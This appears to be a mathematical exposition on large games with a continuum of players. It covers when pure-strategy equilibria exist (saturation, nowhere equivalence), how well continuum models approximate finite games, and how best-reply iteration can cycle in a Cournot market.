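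We count two distributions as close if continuous functions of the action have nearly the same average under both. The distributions on a closed interval then form a compact convex set, and a theorem by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extends Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to such sets. However, the distributions that the best replies can produce may no longer form a convex set, which the theorem requires.

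### A game without an equilibrium

*On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 1997) constructs games of this kind that have no pure-strategy equilibrium, answering a question open since Schmeidler's 1973 paper. In one of these games, each player t in [0, 1] chooses an action from [−1, 1] and wants its absolute value to be t. If the distribution of actions is uniform on [−1, 1], player t is indifferent between t and −t. If it is not uniform, each player prefers one of the signs, and these preferences push the distribution towards the uniform one.

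The following payoff function has the same effect. It takes its sine from a related game that Sun (2013), in *Economies and Games with Many Agents*, modelled on theirs:

uₜ(a, ν) = ℓ sin(πt/ℓ)·a − 2·||a| − t|.

Here ν is the distribution of actions, and ℓ measures how far it is from uniform. Specifically, ℓ is the largest difference, over x from −1 to 1, between the share of players with actions up to x and (x + 1)/2, the share under the uniform distribution. If ℓ = 0, the first term is 0. The payoff is jointly continuous in a, ν and t, so it falls outside Rath's conditions only in the number of statistics.

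Since ℓ is at most 1, the first term changes by at most 1 when a changes by 1, while the second term lowers the payoff by 2 for each unit by which |a| differs from t. The best reply is therefore always t or −t. Player t prefers t if the sine is positive and −t if it is negative. The sine changes sign at every multiple of ℓ, so the players' actions are positive and negative in alternating intervals of length ℓ.

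Suppose every player t chooses t. No player then chooses a negative action, whereas half would under the uniform distribution, so ℓ = ½. Players with t > ½ now prefer −t. If they switch, the actions fill the intervals from −1 to −½ and from 0 to ½. Half the actions are then at most −½, compared with a quarter under the uniform distribution, so ℓ falls to ¼. In the next round of replies, the actions fill four intervals and ℓ = ⅛.

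Stripes of any width ℓ produce a distribution whose distance from the uniform one is at most ℓ/2. As x crosses a stripe, the share of actions up to x grows at the rate 1 or 0 instead of ½, so its difference from the uniform share changes by ℓ/2, then changes back over the next stripe. The difference is the same at x and −x, because exactly one of the actions t and −t is in use for each t, and it is zero at the ends of the interval. It therefore zigzags within a band of height ℓ/2 that contains zero. In an equilibrium, ℓ must equal the distribution's distance from the uniform one, so ℓ ≤ ℓ/2, which gives ℓ = 0. The only possible equilibrium distribution is therefore the uniform one.

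### Half of every interval

At the uniform distribution, both t and −t are best replies for player t. Let E be the set of players t who choose t rather than −t. For 0 ≤ c < d ≤ 1, only players between c and d can choose actions between c and d, and the uniform distribution gives these actions a share of (d − c)/2. So E must contain exactly half of the players in every interval.

No measurable group does this. By Lebesgue's density theorem, for almost every point t of a measurable set E, the share of the interval from t − h to t + h that belongs to E tends to 1 as h shrinks to zero. Here that share is ½ for every h, so E has measure zero. This contradicts the requirement that E contain half of the population, so the game has no equilibrium.

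Lusin's theorem points to the same conflict. Close neighbours mostly act alike in a measurable profile, but an equilibrium of this game would require them to split evenly at every scale. Approximate equilibria do exist. If the players form alternating stripes of width w, then ℓ is at most w/2 and nobody can gain more than 2ℓ ≤ w by changing sign.

### Where the existence proof breaks down

If everyone chooses the positive sign, the best replies to the uniform distribution produce the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. If everyone chooses the negative sign, they produce the uniform distribution on [−1, 0]. The best replies cannot produce the average of these two, which is the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], so the set of distributions they can produce is not convex. The set is also not closed, because the striped profiles produce distributions arbitrarily close to that average.

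If payoffs depended on only finitely many statistics, Lyapunov's theorem would guarantee a suitable group of players to choose the positive sign. For example, if the players from ¼ to ¾ choose the positive sign and the others the negative sign, half of the actions are positive and the mean action is 0, as under the uniform distribution. We can match any finite list of statistics this way, but no group matches every statistic at once.

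He, Sun and Sun (2017), in *Modeling infinitely many agents*, use a simpler payoff, −(a + t)²(a − t)², to show that players' labels matter. Player t's best replies are t and −t whatever the others do, so the game has many equilibria, but none in which actions are uniformly distributed on [−1, 1]. In their second game, the players from 0 to ½ cover all these payoff functions once, and the players from ½ to 1 cover them again. This game has an equilibrium with the uniform distribution, in which everyone in the lower half chooses the positive sign and everyone in the upper half chooses the negative sign. The two games have the same distribution of payoff functions across players but different sets of equilibrium action distributions.

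### Equilibrium distributions

In 1984 Andreu Mas-Colell avoided the problem by leaving out the players. Carmona (2005), in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, gives the definition. An equilibrium distribution is a probability distribution τ over pairs (u, a) of a payoff function and an action such that

- the payoff functions have the same distribution in τ as in the population, and
- with probability 1, a is a best reply for a player with payoff u to the distribution of actions in τ.

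Mas-Colell proved that an equilibrium distribution exists whenever payoffs are continuous and the actions form a compact metric space, such as a closed interval or a closed and bounded set of vectors. The proof does not need Lyapunov's theorem to show that the set of best replies to a given distribution of actions is convex. This set contains the distributions over pairs (u, a) that match the population's distribution of payoff functions and put all their weight on best replies. Any mixture of two such distributions has the same properties, so the set is convex.

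In the game with signs, let τ assign half of the weight of each payoff function uₜ to the action t and half to −t. The actions are then uniform on [−1, 1], and t and −t are both best replies under uₜ, so τ is an equilibrium distribution. It specifies what fraction of the players with a given payoff choose each action, but not which players do. With only one player for each payoff function, no measurable profile has these fractions. We can also read τ as a mixed strategy in which every player chooses the sign by tossing a fair coin. He and colleagues show, for their payoff −(a + t)²(a − t)², that no pure profile reproduces this mixed equilibrium.

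Every equilibrium profile generates an equilibrium distribution, so the only question is when an equilibrium distribution comes from an equilibrium profile. The distribution may be enough to predict total sales or the spread of prices, but identifying which firms charge the high prices requires a profile.

### Countably many actions or payoff functions

Carmona proves that if there are countably many actions or countably many payoff functions, every action distribution that appears in an equilibrium distribution also comes from an equilibrium profile on [0, 1]. Together with Mas-Colell's theorem, this implies that continuous games of either kind have an equilibrium. Khan and Sun had already proved existence for countably many actions in 1995.

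To see why countably many actions help, suppose that in the game with signs only the sizes 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 are available. Players from 0 to 0.1 then want an action of size 0.05, and those below 0.05 can choose the positive sign while the others choose the negative sign. The other nine groups can split in the same way, so each of the twenty actions has a share of 0.05. The general proof has to find a separate group of players for each action a, such that a is a best reply for everyone in the group and the group has the measure that the equilibrium distribution gives to a. By a theorem of Bollobás and Varopoulos, such groups exist if, for every finite list of actions, the set of players with at least one best reply on the list has at least the measure that the distribution gives to the list. An equilibrium distribution meets this condition because it pairs each payoff function only with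 best replies.

With countably many payoff functions, we can treat the players who share a payoff function as one group. Such a group can produce any distribution of actions. For example, if the players from 0 to 0.1 share a payoff function and their actions should be uniformly distributed on [0, 1], player t can choose 10t. The action set may then be any compact metric space.

With countably many payoff functions, the profile reproduces all of τ, the joint distribution of payoff functions and actions. With countably many actions, it may reproduce only the distribution of actions. Suppose that player t chooses 0 or 1 and receives the payoff t either way. In one equilibrium distribution, half of the players with each payoff function choose 1. By the density theorem, no profile does this. But if the players up to ½ choose 1 and the others choose 0, the shares of the two actions are the same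 as in that distribution. *On the equivalence of large individualized and distributionalized games* (Khan, Rath and colleagues, 2017) also gives an example with two actions in which some equilibrium distributions do not come from any equilibrium profile.

This gap matters if payoffs depend on who does what. In *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, by Khan, Rath and colleagues, each player also has a trait, such as age or income, and payoffs depend on the joint distribution of traits and actions. One of their games has two actions, Heads and Tails. Player i has age i, and ages are uniform on [0, 1]. The payoff from Heads is minus the share of the population that is younger than i and plays Heads, and the payoff from Tails is the same with Tails in place of Heads. Each player therefore prefers the action that is less common among younger players.

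Let D(i) be the share of younger players who choose Heads minus the share who choose Tails. D starts at 0 and changes continuously with i. Wherever D is positive, everyone chooses Tails, which lowers it, so it can never rise above 0. By the same reasoning, it can never fall below 0, so it is always 0. Half of the players in every interval must then choose Heads, which is impossible, so the game has no equilibrium. It would have one if payoffs distinguished only ten age groups, or any countable number of them.

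### Saturated player spaces

In all of these games the interval has too few measurable groups. We can build every measurable group, up to a set of measure zero, from the intervals with rational endpoints by taking complements and countable unions. A player space is countably generated if we can build its measurable groups in this way from countably many of them. It is saturated if no group of positive measure is countably generated on its own.

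For example, let each player's label be a record of fair coin tosses, one for every real number. A measurable assignment of continuous payoffs can use only countably many of the tosses, up to a set of measure zero, so some toss does not affect payoffs. In the game with signs, players for whom that toss came up heads can choose t and the others −t, where t is now the number that determines the player's payoff. Exactly half of the players in every range of t then choose the positive sign, and the profile is an equilibrium.

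Suppose a player space is saturated. Then for any assignment of payoff functions to players, and any distribution τ over pairs of payoff functions and actions that matches the assignment's distribution of payoff functions, some measurable action profile gives τ as the joint distribution of payoff functions and actions. Since Mas-Colell's theorem provides an equilibrium distribution, every continuous game on the space has an equilibrium profile. Keisler and Sun proved the converse in 2009. If a nonatomic player space is not saturated, then for every uncountable compact metric action set, some continuous game on the space has no equilibrium. *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology* proves the same for payoffs that depend on traits, even with only two actions, provided that the traits have a nonatomic distribution.

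The drawback is that this requires an unfamiliar set of players. He and Sun (2013), in *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence*, point out that complete separable metric spaces with their usual measurable sets are countably generated, which rules out the interval, the square and most of the player spaces in applied models.

### Nowhere equivalence

On a saturated space of players, an equilibrium exists for every assignment of payoffs. A given model has only one assignment, so He and colleagues compare the collection of all measurable groups of players with the collection of groups that we can define by the players' payoffs, such as everyone with t below 0.3. The first collection is nowhere equivalent to the second if every group D of positive measure has a measurable subgroup that differs, by a set of positive measure, from the intersection of D with any payoff-defined group. In other words,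 within any group of positive measure, players' payoffs do not fully determine which subgroups they belong to.

When the players form an interval, a player's payoff function in the game with signs determines t, so the condition fails. The condition holds if the players are the points (t, s) of the unit square and their payoff functions depend only on t. Players with s below ½ can then choose t while the others choose −t. This makes the distribution of actions uniform, so it is an equilibrium.

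Having two players with each payoff function is not enough to satisfy the condition. In the game in which the payoff functions run through the interval twice, each player in the lower half of the population has a different payoff function, so the condition fails for that half. The two players with each payoff function could split evenly between the signs, but an equilibrium might require a third of the players with each payoff function to choose the positive sign, and no measurable profile of this population does that. The condition holds exactly when we can give each player a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers are uniformly distributed and independent of payoffs. We can then use these numbers to split the players with each payoff function in any proportions.

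If the groups defined by payoffs are countably generated, He and colleagues proved that nowhere equivalence is necessary and sufficient for every game with such payoffs, including games with traits, to have an equilibrium. It is also necessary and sufficient for any two games with the same distribution of payoffs and traits to have the same equilibrium distributions of actions. If the condition fails, some game has no equilibrium, but a particular game may still have one, like the game with payoff −(a + t)²(a − t)² on the interval. He and colleagues proved necessity using games with different action sets. He and Sun then showed that the condition is necessary even if all the games share one uncountable compact action set, such as [0, 1].

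Saturation is the special case in which the player space is nowhere equivalent to every countably generated collection of its groups. Nowhere equivalence is easier to arrange, since we can replace each player with a continuum of copies, as in the square. He and colleagues warn that copying players may not be appropriate if payoffs are meant to capture what is peculiar to an individual.

Otsuka (2025), in *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation*, removes the assumption that the groups defined by payoffs and traits are countably generated. This assumption can fail when traits come from an arbitrary set instead of, say, a list of numbers. Otsuka works with conditional distributions, which give the shares of the actions within each payoff or trait group, instead of the distribution of actions in the whole population. Sets of conditional distributions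 are convex and closed exactly when nowhere equivalence holds, whether or not the groups are countably generated.

For the distribution in the whole population, the equivalence does not hold without the assumption. On a saturated space, the sets of distributions are convex and closed even when payoffs define every measurable group of players and nowhere equivalence therefore fails. Otsuka's result implies that a game with nowhere equivalence has an equilibrium for any measurable space of traits. The trait can be the player's own label, so payoffs may depend on the joint distribution of players and actions.

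### Mixed strategies with any number of players

*All Games Have Equilibria* allows a player set of any size but assumes that each player has a bounded payoff at every combination of actions. The payoffs in the game with signs are defined only at measurable profiles, so we would have to define them at all other profiles before applying the theorem. The theorem would then give an equilibrium in finitely additive mixed strategies. It would not give a measurable profile of pure actions, and when a continuum of players draw their actions independently, the resulting profile need not be measurable.

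For instance, in the earlier game where only the players in the nonmeasurable group V prefer action 1, everyone choosing their preferred action is an equilibrium in this sense, although the nonatomic model has no equilibrium. The paper lists games with infinite populations as a direction for future work.

### Averages of infinite lists

The same obstacle arises when payoffs depend on an average with infinitely many coordinates, such as the average consumption plan for an infinite sequence of dates. Lyapunov's theorem fails there, as Lyapunov himself showed with an example. Sun uses a version of that example built from the Walsh functions W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. W₀ is always 1, and each of the others is 1 for half of the players and −1 for the other half. W₁ is 1 on the first half of the interval of players and −1 on the second, W₂ changes sign at every quarter, and later functions have finer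 patterns.

Suppose each player t either does nothing or adds Wₙ(t)/2ⁿ to the nth total for every n. If everyone contributes, the totals are (1, 0, 0, …), and if nobody does, they are all 0. If the set of possible totals were convex, some group E of contributors would produce (½, 0, 0, …). E would then contain half of all players, and every later Walsh function would equal 1 on half of E and −1 on the other half. For any interval between neighbouring multiples of 1/2ᵏ, some linear combination of Walsh functions equals 1 on the interval and 0 elsewhere. E would therefore contain half of every such interval, contradicting the density theorem.

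We can still get as close as we like to the required totals. If the contributors are the players for whom Wₙ is 1, for some n above 0, every total is right except number n, which is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ instead of 0. For n = 10 the error is 1/2048. So an approximate version of Lyapunov's theorem still holds, and Sun cites a 1986 result of Khan that gives approximate equilibria when payoffs are linear in the player's own action.

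Guaranteeing an exact equilibrium requires one of the remedies already described. Sun proves that every infinite-dimensional Banach space (a complete vector space with a notion of length) contains a compact action set for which some game on the interval has no equilibrium. If payoffs are continuous, it is enough to have countably many actions, countably many payoff functions, or a saturated player space. Sun also shows that saturation is necessary: any such Banach space contains a compact action set for which every unsaturated nonatomic player space has a game without an equilibrium. *Saturation and the Integration of Banach Valued Correspondences* explains that saturated spaces inherit the results on integrals of correspondences first proved for Loeb spaces, a class of saturated spaces from nonstandard analysis.

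## How well a continuum stands in for many players

Each member of a real population moves the aggregate a little, and a continuum model ignores this effect. We can measure how far ignoring it shifts the players' actions and how much it lowers their payoffs. We also have to check whether the finite game has an equilibrium.

### The cost of ignoring one's own effect

Suppose each of n players chooses a number x from 0 to 6 and has the payoff (12 − a)x − x², where a is the average action. Wardrop players treat a as fixed, so they set 12 − a − 2x to zero. They all choose the same action, so a = x and 12 = 3x. The Wardrop action is therefore 4 for every n, as with a continuum of players.

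Nash players know that one more unit of x raises a by 1/n, which lowers their payoff by x/n, so they set 12 − a − 2x − x/n to zero. They again all choose the same action, 12/(3 + 1/n).

To see how much the Wardrop players lose, let everyone choose 4 and let one player switch to 4 + d. The average becomes 4 + d/n, and the player's payoff is

(8 − d/n)(4 + d) − (4 + d)² = 16 − 4d/n − (1 + 1/n)d².

This is highest at d = −2/(n + 1), where the gain is 4/(n(n + 1)).

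| Players | Nash action | Largest gain from deviating when everyone chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.43 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 3.99 | 0.0004 |

The two actions differ by 4/(3n + 1), which shrinks like 1/n, while the gain shrinks like 1/n². A payoff is flat near its peak, so a small error in the action lowers the payoff very little.

### Bounds for other games

Suppose each player's payoff changes by at most L when the average moves by one unit, and no two of a player's actions are more than Δ apart. A player who switches actions at a Wardrop equilibrium moves the average by at most Δ/n. The switch would gain nothing if the average stayed fixed, so it gains at most LΔ/n. Every Wardrop equilibrium is therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε = LΔ/n, whether or not payoffs are concave. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) gives a result of this kind for aggregative games with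 coupling constraints, which are joint limits on the players' actions, such as road capacity. In the example, L and Δ are both 6, so the bound is 36/n. This is much larger than the true gain because the bound doesn't account for the flat peak.

*The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (2024) concludes that players in a large finite game do nearly as well as possible by copying their counterparts in the continuum game.

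A profile can be far from any Nash equilibrium even when no player can gain much by deviating. Carmona and Podczeck (2021), in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, describe a game in which each of n players chooses a number from 0 to 1 and receives the average of all the choices, including their own. Choosing 1 is best whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1. If everyone chooses 0, the profile is as far as possible from that equilibrium, yet a player who switches to 1 gains only 1/n. Players who treat the average as fixed are indifferent between all their choices, so every profile is a Wardrop equilibrium, including this one.

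To bound the distance between the two equilibria, we need payoffs that penalise such drift. Let Fᵢ(x) be player i's marginal cost at the profile x with the average held fixed, which is −∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ. The game is strongly monotone with modulus α > 0 if, for all profiles x and y,

Σ(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ α Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)².

In our example, Fᵢ = a + 2xᵢ − 12 and α = 2. More generally, Jacquot and Wan show that the condition holds if the cost per unit never falls as the aggregate rises and each player's private benefit is strongly concave.

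Let w be a Wardrop equilibrium and v a Nash equilibrium, and suppose that the action sets are intervals. Nash players also count the marginal cost Dᵢ of their own effect on the average, whose size is at most L/n. Since neither group can gain by moving a little towards the other's profile,

ΣFᵢ(w)(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0 and Σ(Fᵢ(v) + Dᵢ)(wᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives

Σ(Fᵢ(v) − Fᵢ(w))(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ ΣDᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ).

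The left side is at least α times the squared distance between v and w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most L/√n times the distance. The distance is therefore at most L/(α√n), and the root-mean-square difference per player is at most L/(αn). In the example this bound is 3/n, and the true difference is 4/(3n + 1).

*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* also bounds this distance. According to *Distributed control and game design*, the bound holds if the marginal costs are strongly monotone either with or without the players' own effects. The only earlier result it cites on the distance, by Haurie and Marcotte, assumes that the population grows by adding identical copies of the players, and it gives no rate. Jacquot and Wan report that Wan later allowed the new players to differ in size and some large players to remain.

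### A finite game with no equilibrium

In the entry game with types A and B, a player who enters gets 1 − 2a if of type A and 2a − 1 if of type B, where a is the share who enter, and staying out pays 0. With a continuum of players, half of them enter. Now let there be n players, where n is odd, and suppose that more than half are of type A and at least one is of type B. If k players enter, there are three possibilities:

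- If k is below (n − 1)/2, every type A player who is out would gain by entering. All of type A would have to be in, but they are more than half of the players.
- If k is above (n − 1)/2, every type A player who is in would gain by leaving. Only type B players could then be in, and they are fewer than half.
- If k = (n − 1)/2, type A players are content. But a type B player who is in gets −1/n and would rather leave, and one who is out would get 1/n by entering.

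So the game has no pure equilibrium. For two players of type A and one of type B, we can check every profile:

| Who enters | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Either A gains 1/3 by entering |
| One A | B gains 1/3 by entering |
| B | B gains 1/3 by leaving |
| One A and B | The A who is in gains 1/3 by leaving |
| Both A | Either A gains 1/3 by leaving |
| Everyone | Either A gains 1 by leaving |

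When (n − 1)/2 players enter, only type B players can gain by deviating, and they gain exactly 1/n. The profile is therefore a 1/n-equilibrium, no matter which players enter. With 1,001 players, no player can gain as much as 0.001.

The problem disappears if n is even. With four players of type A and two of type B, there is an equilibrium in which both B players and one A enter. The share is then ½, the entrants get 0, and another A would lose 1/3 by joining them. Adding one player can create or destroy the equilibrium, however large the population is.

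### Rounding with the Shapley–Folkman theorem

The Shapley–Folkman theorem, which we used to prove Lyapunov's theorem, also shows why such near misses are small. If 100 players each choose 0 or 1, their total can be any whole number up to 100. To reach a total of 40.3, we can let 40 players choose 1 and 59 choose 0, so only one player must choose a value that is not allowed, 0.3. With q totals to match instead of one, at most q players must do so, however many players there are.

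To prove this, write each player's contribution to the required totals as a weighted average of points in that player's set. Each player's weights must sum to one and the contributions must add up to the q totals, which gives n + q linear equations. If such a system has a nonnegative solution, it has one with at most n + q positive entries. Every player needs at least one positive weight, so at most q players have two or more, and each of the others uses a single point of their own set.

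Liu, Oudjane and Wan (2020), in *Approximate Nash equilibria in large non-convex aggregative games*, use the theorem to construct an approximate equilibrium. One of their applications is the charging of electric cars, in which each owner can choose between only two power levels, 3.7 and 7 kilowatts. The construction has three steps:

1. Fill the gaps in each player's action set. An action in a gap costs the lowest average cost of any mixture of real actions that averages to it.
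2. Find a pure equilibrium of this convexified game. One exists by Kakutani's theorem. Each player's equilibrium action is a mixture of real actions, all of which are best replies to what the others are doing.
3. Replace each player's mixture with one of the real actions in it, so that the totals change as little as possible.

Let Δ be the largest distance between two actions of the same player. By the Shapley–Folkman theorem, step 3 changes the sum of all actions by at most √q·Δ. The average that a player faces therefore changes by at most (√q + 1)Δ/n, where the extra Δ accounts for the player's own rounding. If costs change by at most H per unit of the average, the result is an ε-equilibrium with

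ε = 2H(√q + 1)Δ/n.

The factor of 2 appears because rounding changes the cost of both the chosen action and the alternative. The action sets must be compact but need not be convex. Costs may jump as a player's own action changes, provided that the cost at a jump is no higher than the values it approaches. Liu and colleagues also allow players' actions to have different weights in the average, and they allow costs that respond more sharply to small changes in the average, which gives a slower rate.

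When the entry game has two players of type A and one of type B, its convexified version has an equilibrium in which each player chooses ¼. The total is ¾, which rounds to 1, so step 3 leaves one entrant. For any odd n, each player chooses (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)) in the corresponding equilibrium, and rounding gives (n − 1)/2 entrants, the profile we found above. The formula for ε gives 8/n, which is eight times the true gain.

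Rounding can also produce an exact equilibrium. In the earlier market with five firms and a fixed cost, each firm produces 1.5 in the symmetric equilibrium of the convexified game. Its rivals then produce 6 in total, which makes it indifferent between producing 0 and 2. The total output of 7.5 rounds to 8, the nearest multiple of 2, so four firms produce 2 and the fifth produces nothing.

Finding the best rounding can be hard when there are several totals. Liu and colleagues therefore also let each player draw an action at random from their mixture, according to its weights. This needs no coordination, but the error shrinks only like 1/√n.

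### Exact equilibria in most large games

Approximate pure equilibria in large games have been known since Rashid (1983), but they can be unsatisfying. In the game where everyone receives the average choice, for example, one 1/n-equilibrium has every player choosing the worst action. Carmona and Podczeck (2020), in *Pure strategy Nash equilibria of large finite-player games*, prove that exact pure equilibria exist in all sufficiently large games with finitely many actions if the distribution of payoff functions is generic. A property is generic if games that have it keep it under small changes, and if every game has others arbitrarily close to it that have the property.

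The entry game is an exception because both types switch at exactly the same share. Suppose type B players get 2a − 1.1 from entering instead of 2a − 1. If n is odd and at least 11, there is now an equilibrium in which (n − 1)/2 players of type A enter and everyone else stays out. A type B player who joined them would get 1/n − 0.1, which is negative.

Their 2021 paper treats actions that vary continuously. It assumes that

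- payoffs depend on a player's own action and finitely many statistics of the others' actions, and are twice continuously differentiable;
- action sets are compact and have a dense interior, and best replies never lie on the boundary;
- the players' payoff functions do not become too dissimilar as the population grows.

Under these conditions, if a sequence of finite games approaches a generic continuum game, every game far enough along the sequence has a strict pure equilibrium. Each player has only one best reply in that equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on players breaking ties in a particular way. Payoff functions may change with n, so the model covers players who take into account their own contribution to the average.

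Smooth payoffs alone do not guarantee an equilibrium, even with many players. Carmona and Podczeck give a game with smooth payoffs that has no equilibrium for any even number of players from four up. The players form two equal groups, conformists and contrarians, and their only best replies are 0 and 1. Conformists choose 1 if the mean of the others is above ½ and 0 if it is below, and contrarians do the opposite. Each player faces an odd number of others, so the mean is never exactly ½. Two conformists cannot choose differently in equilibrium, because the one who chose 0 would face the higher mean. If all conformists choose 0, the contrarians choose 1, but the conformists then face a mean above ½ and want to switch. The reverse happens if they all choose 1.

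In the generic games, each player has a single best reply at the equilibrium, and the curve of average best replies crosses the diagonal rather than just touching it. A small change in payoffs then moves the crossing only slightly. If the curve only touches the diagonal, a small change can remove the equilibrium. Suppose each player's payoff from action x is −(x − b(m))², where m is the average of the others' actions and b(m) = m + (m − ½)² near ½. The continuum game has an equilibrium at ½. Adding 2x/n to the payoffs in the n-player game raises best replies by 1/n, so near ½ every player wants to exceed the average of the others. They cannot all do so, and no equilibrium remains near ½. If we subtract 2x/n instead, there are equilibria at ½ − 1/√n and ½ + 1/√n, and both approach ½ as n grows.

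Carmona and Podczeck prove that, in their model, every equilibrium of every continuum game, generic or not, is the limit of strict pure equilibria of some sequence of finite games that approaches the continuum game. The payoff functions in these finite games may differ slightly from those in the continuum game, as they do here.

### Do limits of finite equilibria solve the continuum game?

Suppose a sequence of larger and larger finite games has equilibria whose aggregates converge to m. Suppose also that payoffs are continuous, all actions lie in one compact set, and the distribution of payoff functions converges to that of the continuum game. Is m the aggregate of an equilibrium of the continuum game?

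If payoffs depend on finitely many totals, the limit m is an equilibrium average of the continuum game. As the number of players grows, one player's deviation moves the average less and less, so in the limit every action in use is a best reply to m. The limiting joint distribution of payoff functions and actions may pair one payoff function with several actions, so it need not be a profile. But m is then an integral of weighted averages of best replies, one for each payoff function. As we saw, replacing the best-reply sets with their convex hulls does not change their integral, so m belongs to Ω(m). The argument also covers ε-equilibria if ε tends to zero. In the entry game, the share of entrants (n − 1)/(2n) tends to ½, the equilibrium share in the continuum.

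An equilibrium of the continuum game need not be the limit of equilibria of a given sequence of finite games. For example, if each player's payoff is the average choice, all players choose 1 in every equilibrium of a finite game, but every profile is an equilibrium of the continuum game.

When payoffs depend on the whole distribution of actions, how well a continuum stands in for many players depends on whether players may randomise. In *A Unifying Closed Graph Property for Equilibria in Large Games* (2020; published in 2025 as *Equilibrium convergence in large games*), Chen, Wu and Xu prove that limits of randomised equilibria of finite games are randomised equilibria of the continuum game. Earlier work by Khan and co-authors required the payoff functions to converge pointwise, but Chen and colleagues need only their distribution to converge. Finite games have randomised equilibria, so the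 result also implies that continuum games do. The proof uses a law of large numbers. If n players with equal weights randomise independently, the average of any function of their actions with values between −1 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/n, so the actual distribution of actions is close to the expected one when n is large.

For pure equilibria the property can fail. In the earlier game with payoff −(a + t)²(a − t)², player t's best replies are t and −t whatever the others do. Take n players with t = 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, and let every other player choose t and the rest −t. This is an exact equilibrium for every n, and the distribution of actions approaches the uniform distribution on [−1, 1]. But with an interval of players, as we saw, only a mixed equilibrium has that distribution. Chen and colleagues show that the limit comes from a pure equilibrium if the player space is saturated, and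 they credit He and colleagues with a version under nowhere equivalence.

In *Infinite Player Noncooperative Games and the Continuity of the Nash Equilibrium Correspondence*, Housman shows that for convex games with equicontinuous payoffs, limits of equilibria are equilibria of the limit game. He also shows that the set of equilibria is "nearly lower hemicontinuous". If it were fully lower hemicontinuous, every equilibrium of the continuum game would be a limit of equilibria of the games in any sequence that converges to that game.

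For games with an exact potential, we can take the limit of the potential instead. In the game with the payoff (12 − a)x − x², if all n players choose x, the potential per player is

12x − x² − (n + 1)x²/(2n),

which is highest at the Nash action. As n grows, it approaches 12x − 3x²/2, which is highest at 4. Γ-convergence is a notion of convergence designed for this kind of argument: if functions converge in this sense, limits of their minimisers minimise the limiting function. *From Nash to Cournot–Nash equilibria via Γ-convergence* (2025) uses it to study when the Nash equilibria of a class of games converge to equilibria with a continuum of players.

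### Replacing infinitely many types with finitely many

A continuum game may be too large to solve if every player has different payoffs or constraints. Jacquot and Wan divide the players into finitely many groups and give everyone in a group the same action set and cost function. If the action sets are convex and costs are convex in a player's own action, there is an equilibrium in which all members of each group take the same action, so we only need to find one action per group.

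Let δ be the largest distance between a player's action set and that of their group, and d the largest difference in marginal costs. Jacquot and Wan assume that the game is strongly monotone in the aggregate, meaning that the sum in the earlier definition, now an integral, is at least β times the squared distance between the two aggregates. They prove that the squared error in the aggregate is at most (C₁δ + C₂d)/β, where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on the grouping. If the game is strongly monotone in the players' actions, the same kind of bound holds for the whole profile. Their proof fails if the integral is merely positive, because profiles may then keep oscillating, like the earlier stripes of binary digits, without settling on a limit.

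If characteristics vary continuously along the interval of players, apart from finitely many jumps, we can cut the interval into short pieces and let the player in the middle of each piece represent it. If a few numbers describe each player, we can instead divide the range of each number into equal parts and group players whose numbers all fall in the same parts.

Jacquot and Wan illustrate the error with their 30 million French households. Each has between 0 and 20 kilowatt-hours of flexible electricity use, uniformly distributed, so the average is 10. The price in each period is proportional to average use in that period. If the peak price rises twice as fast with use as the off-peak price, the two prices are equal in equilibrium, and the average household uses 6.67 kilowatt-hours off-peak and 3.33 at peak. Dividing the households into ten equal groups and giving each household the largest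 amount in its group makes total use 10 percent too high and raises the two averages to 7.33 and 3.67. With I groups, total use is too high by a fraction 1/I, while the general bound shrinks only like 1/√I. For ten groups, the bound is 8.9 kilowatt-hours per household, and the actual error is 0.75. The error in this example is zero if the middle household represents each group.

We can also replace each group with a single large player and compute a Nash equilibrium. The same bounds then hold if we add to d the largest effect that a player's own weight has on their marginal cost. This effect must vanish as the number of players grows. *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (2018) studies this approach for games with a joint constraint, such as a cap on total peak consumption. One household among infinitely many cannot breach or restore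 the cap, so the equilibrium condition must cover joint changes by groups of players that keep the total within the cap.

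## Computing a fixed point

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to start from any profile, replace every action with a best reply, and repeat until the profile stops changing. If it does, the final profile is a fixed point of the joint best reply and therefore an equilibrium. But the process may never stop, even in the three-firm market, whose only equilibrium is (3.5, 2.5, 1.5).

### Replying at the same time

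Suppose the three firms start with the outputs 5, 4 and 3. Firm 1 faces a rival output of 7, so its best reply is (11 − 7)/2 = 2. Firm 2 faces 8 and replies with 1, and firm 3 faces 9 and replies with 0. The best replies to (2, 1, 0) are 5, 4 and 3 again. The firms alternate between these two profiles forever, and the equilibrium lies halfway between them.

To see why, let eᵢ be the amount by which firm i's output exceeds its equilibrium output, and E the sum of these errors over n firms. A firm cuts its best reply by half a unit for each extra unit its rivals produce, so its next error is

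eᵢ′ = −(E − eᵢ)/2.

Adding up over the n firms gives

E′ = −((n − 1)/2)·E.

The difference between two firms' errors halves in every round, so only the error in the total can prevent convergence. With two firms, that error also halves each round and changes sign. With three firms it is multiplied by −1, which produces the endless cycle. With four it is multiplied by −3/2, so it grows.

For example, if a fourth firm with a unit cost of 2 joins the market, the equilibrium is (3, 2, 1, 2). If every firm starts only 0.4 above its equilibrium output, all four shut down in the seventh round. In the next round they produce their monopoly outputs, (5.5, 5, 4.5, 5), and they then alternate between zero and these outputs.

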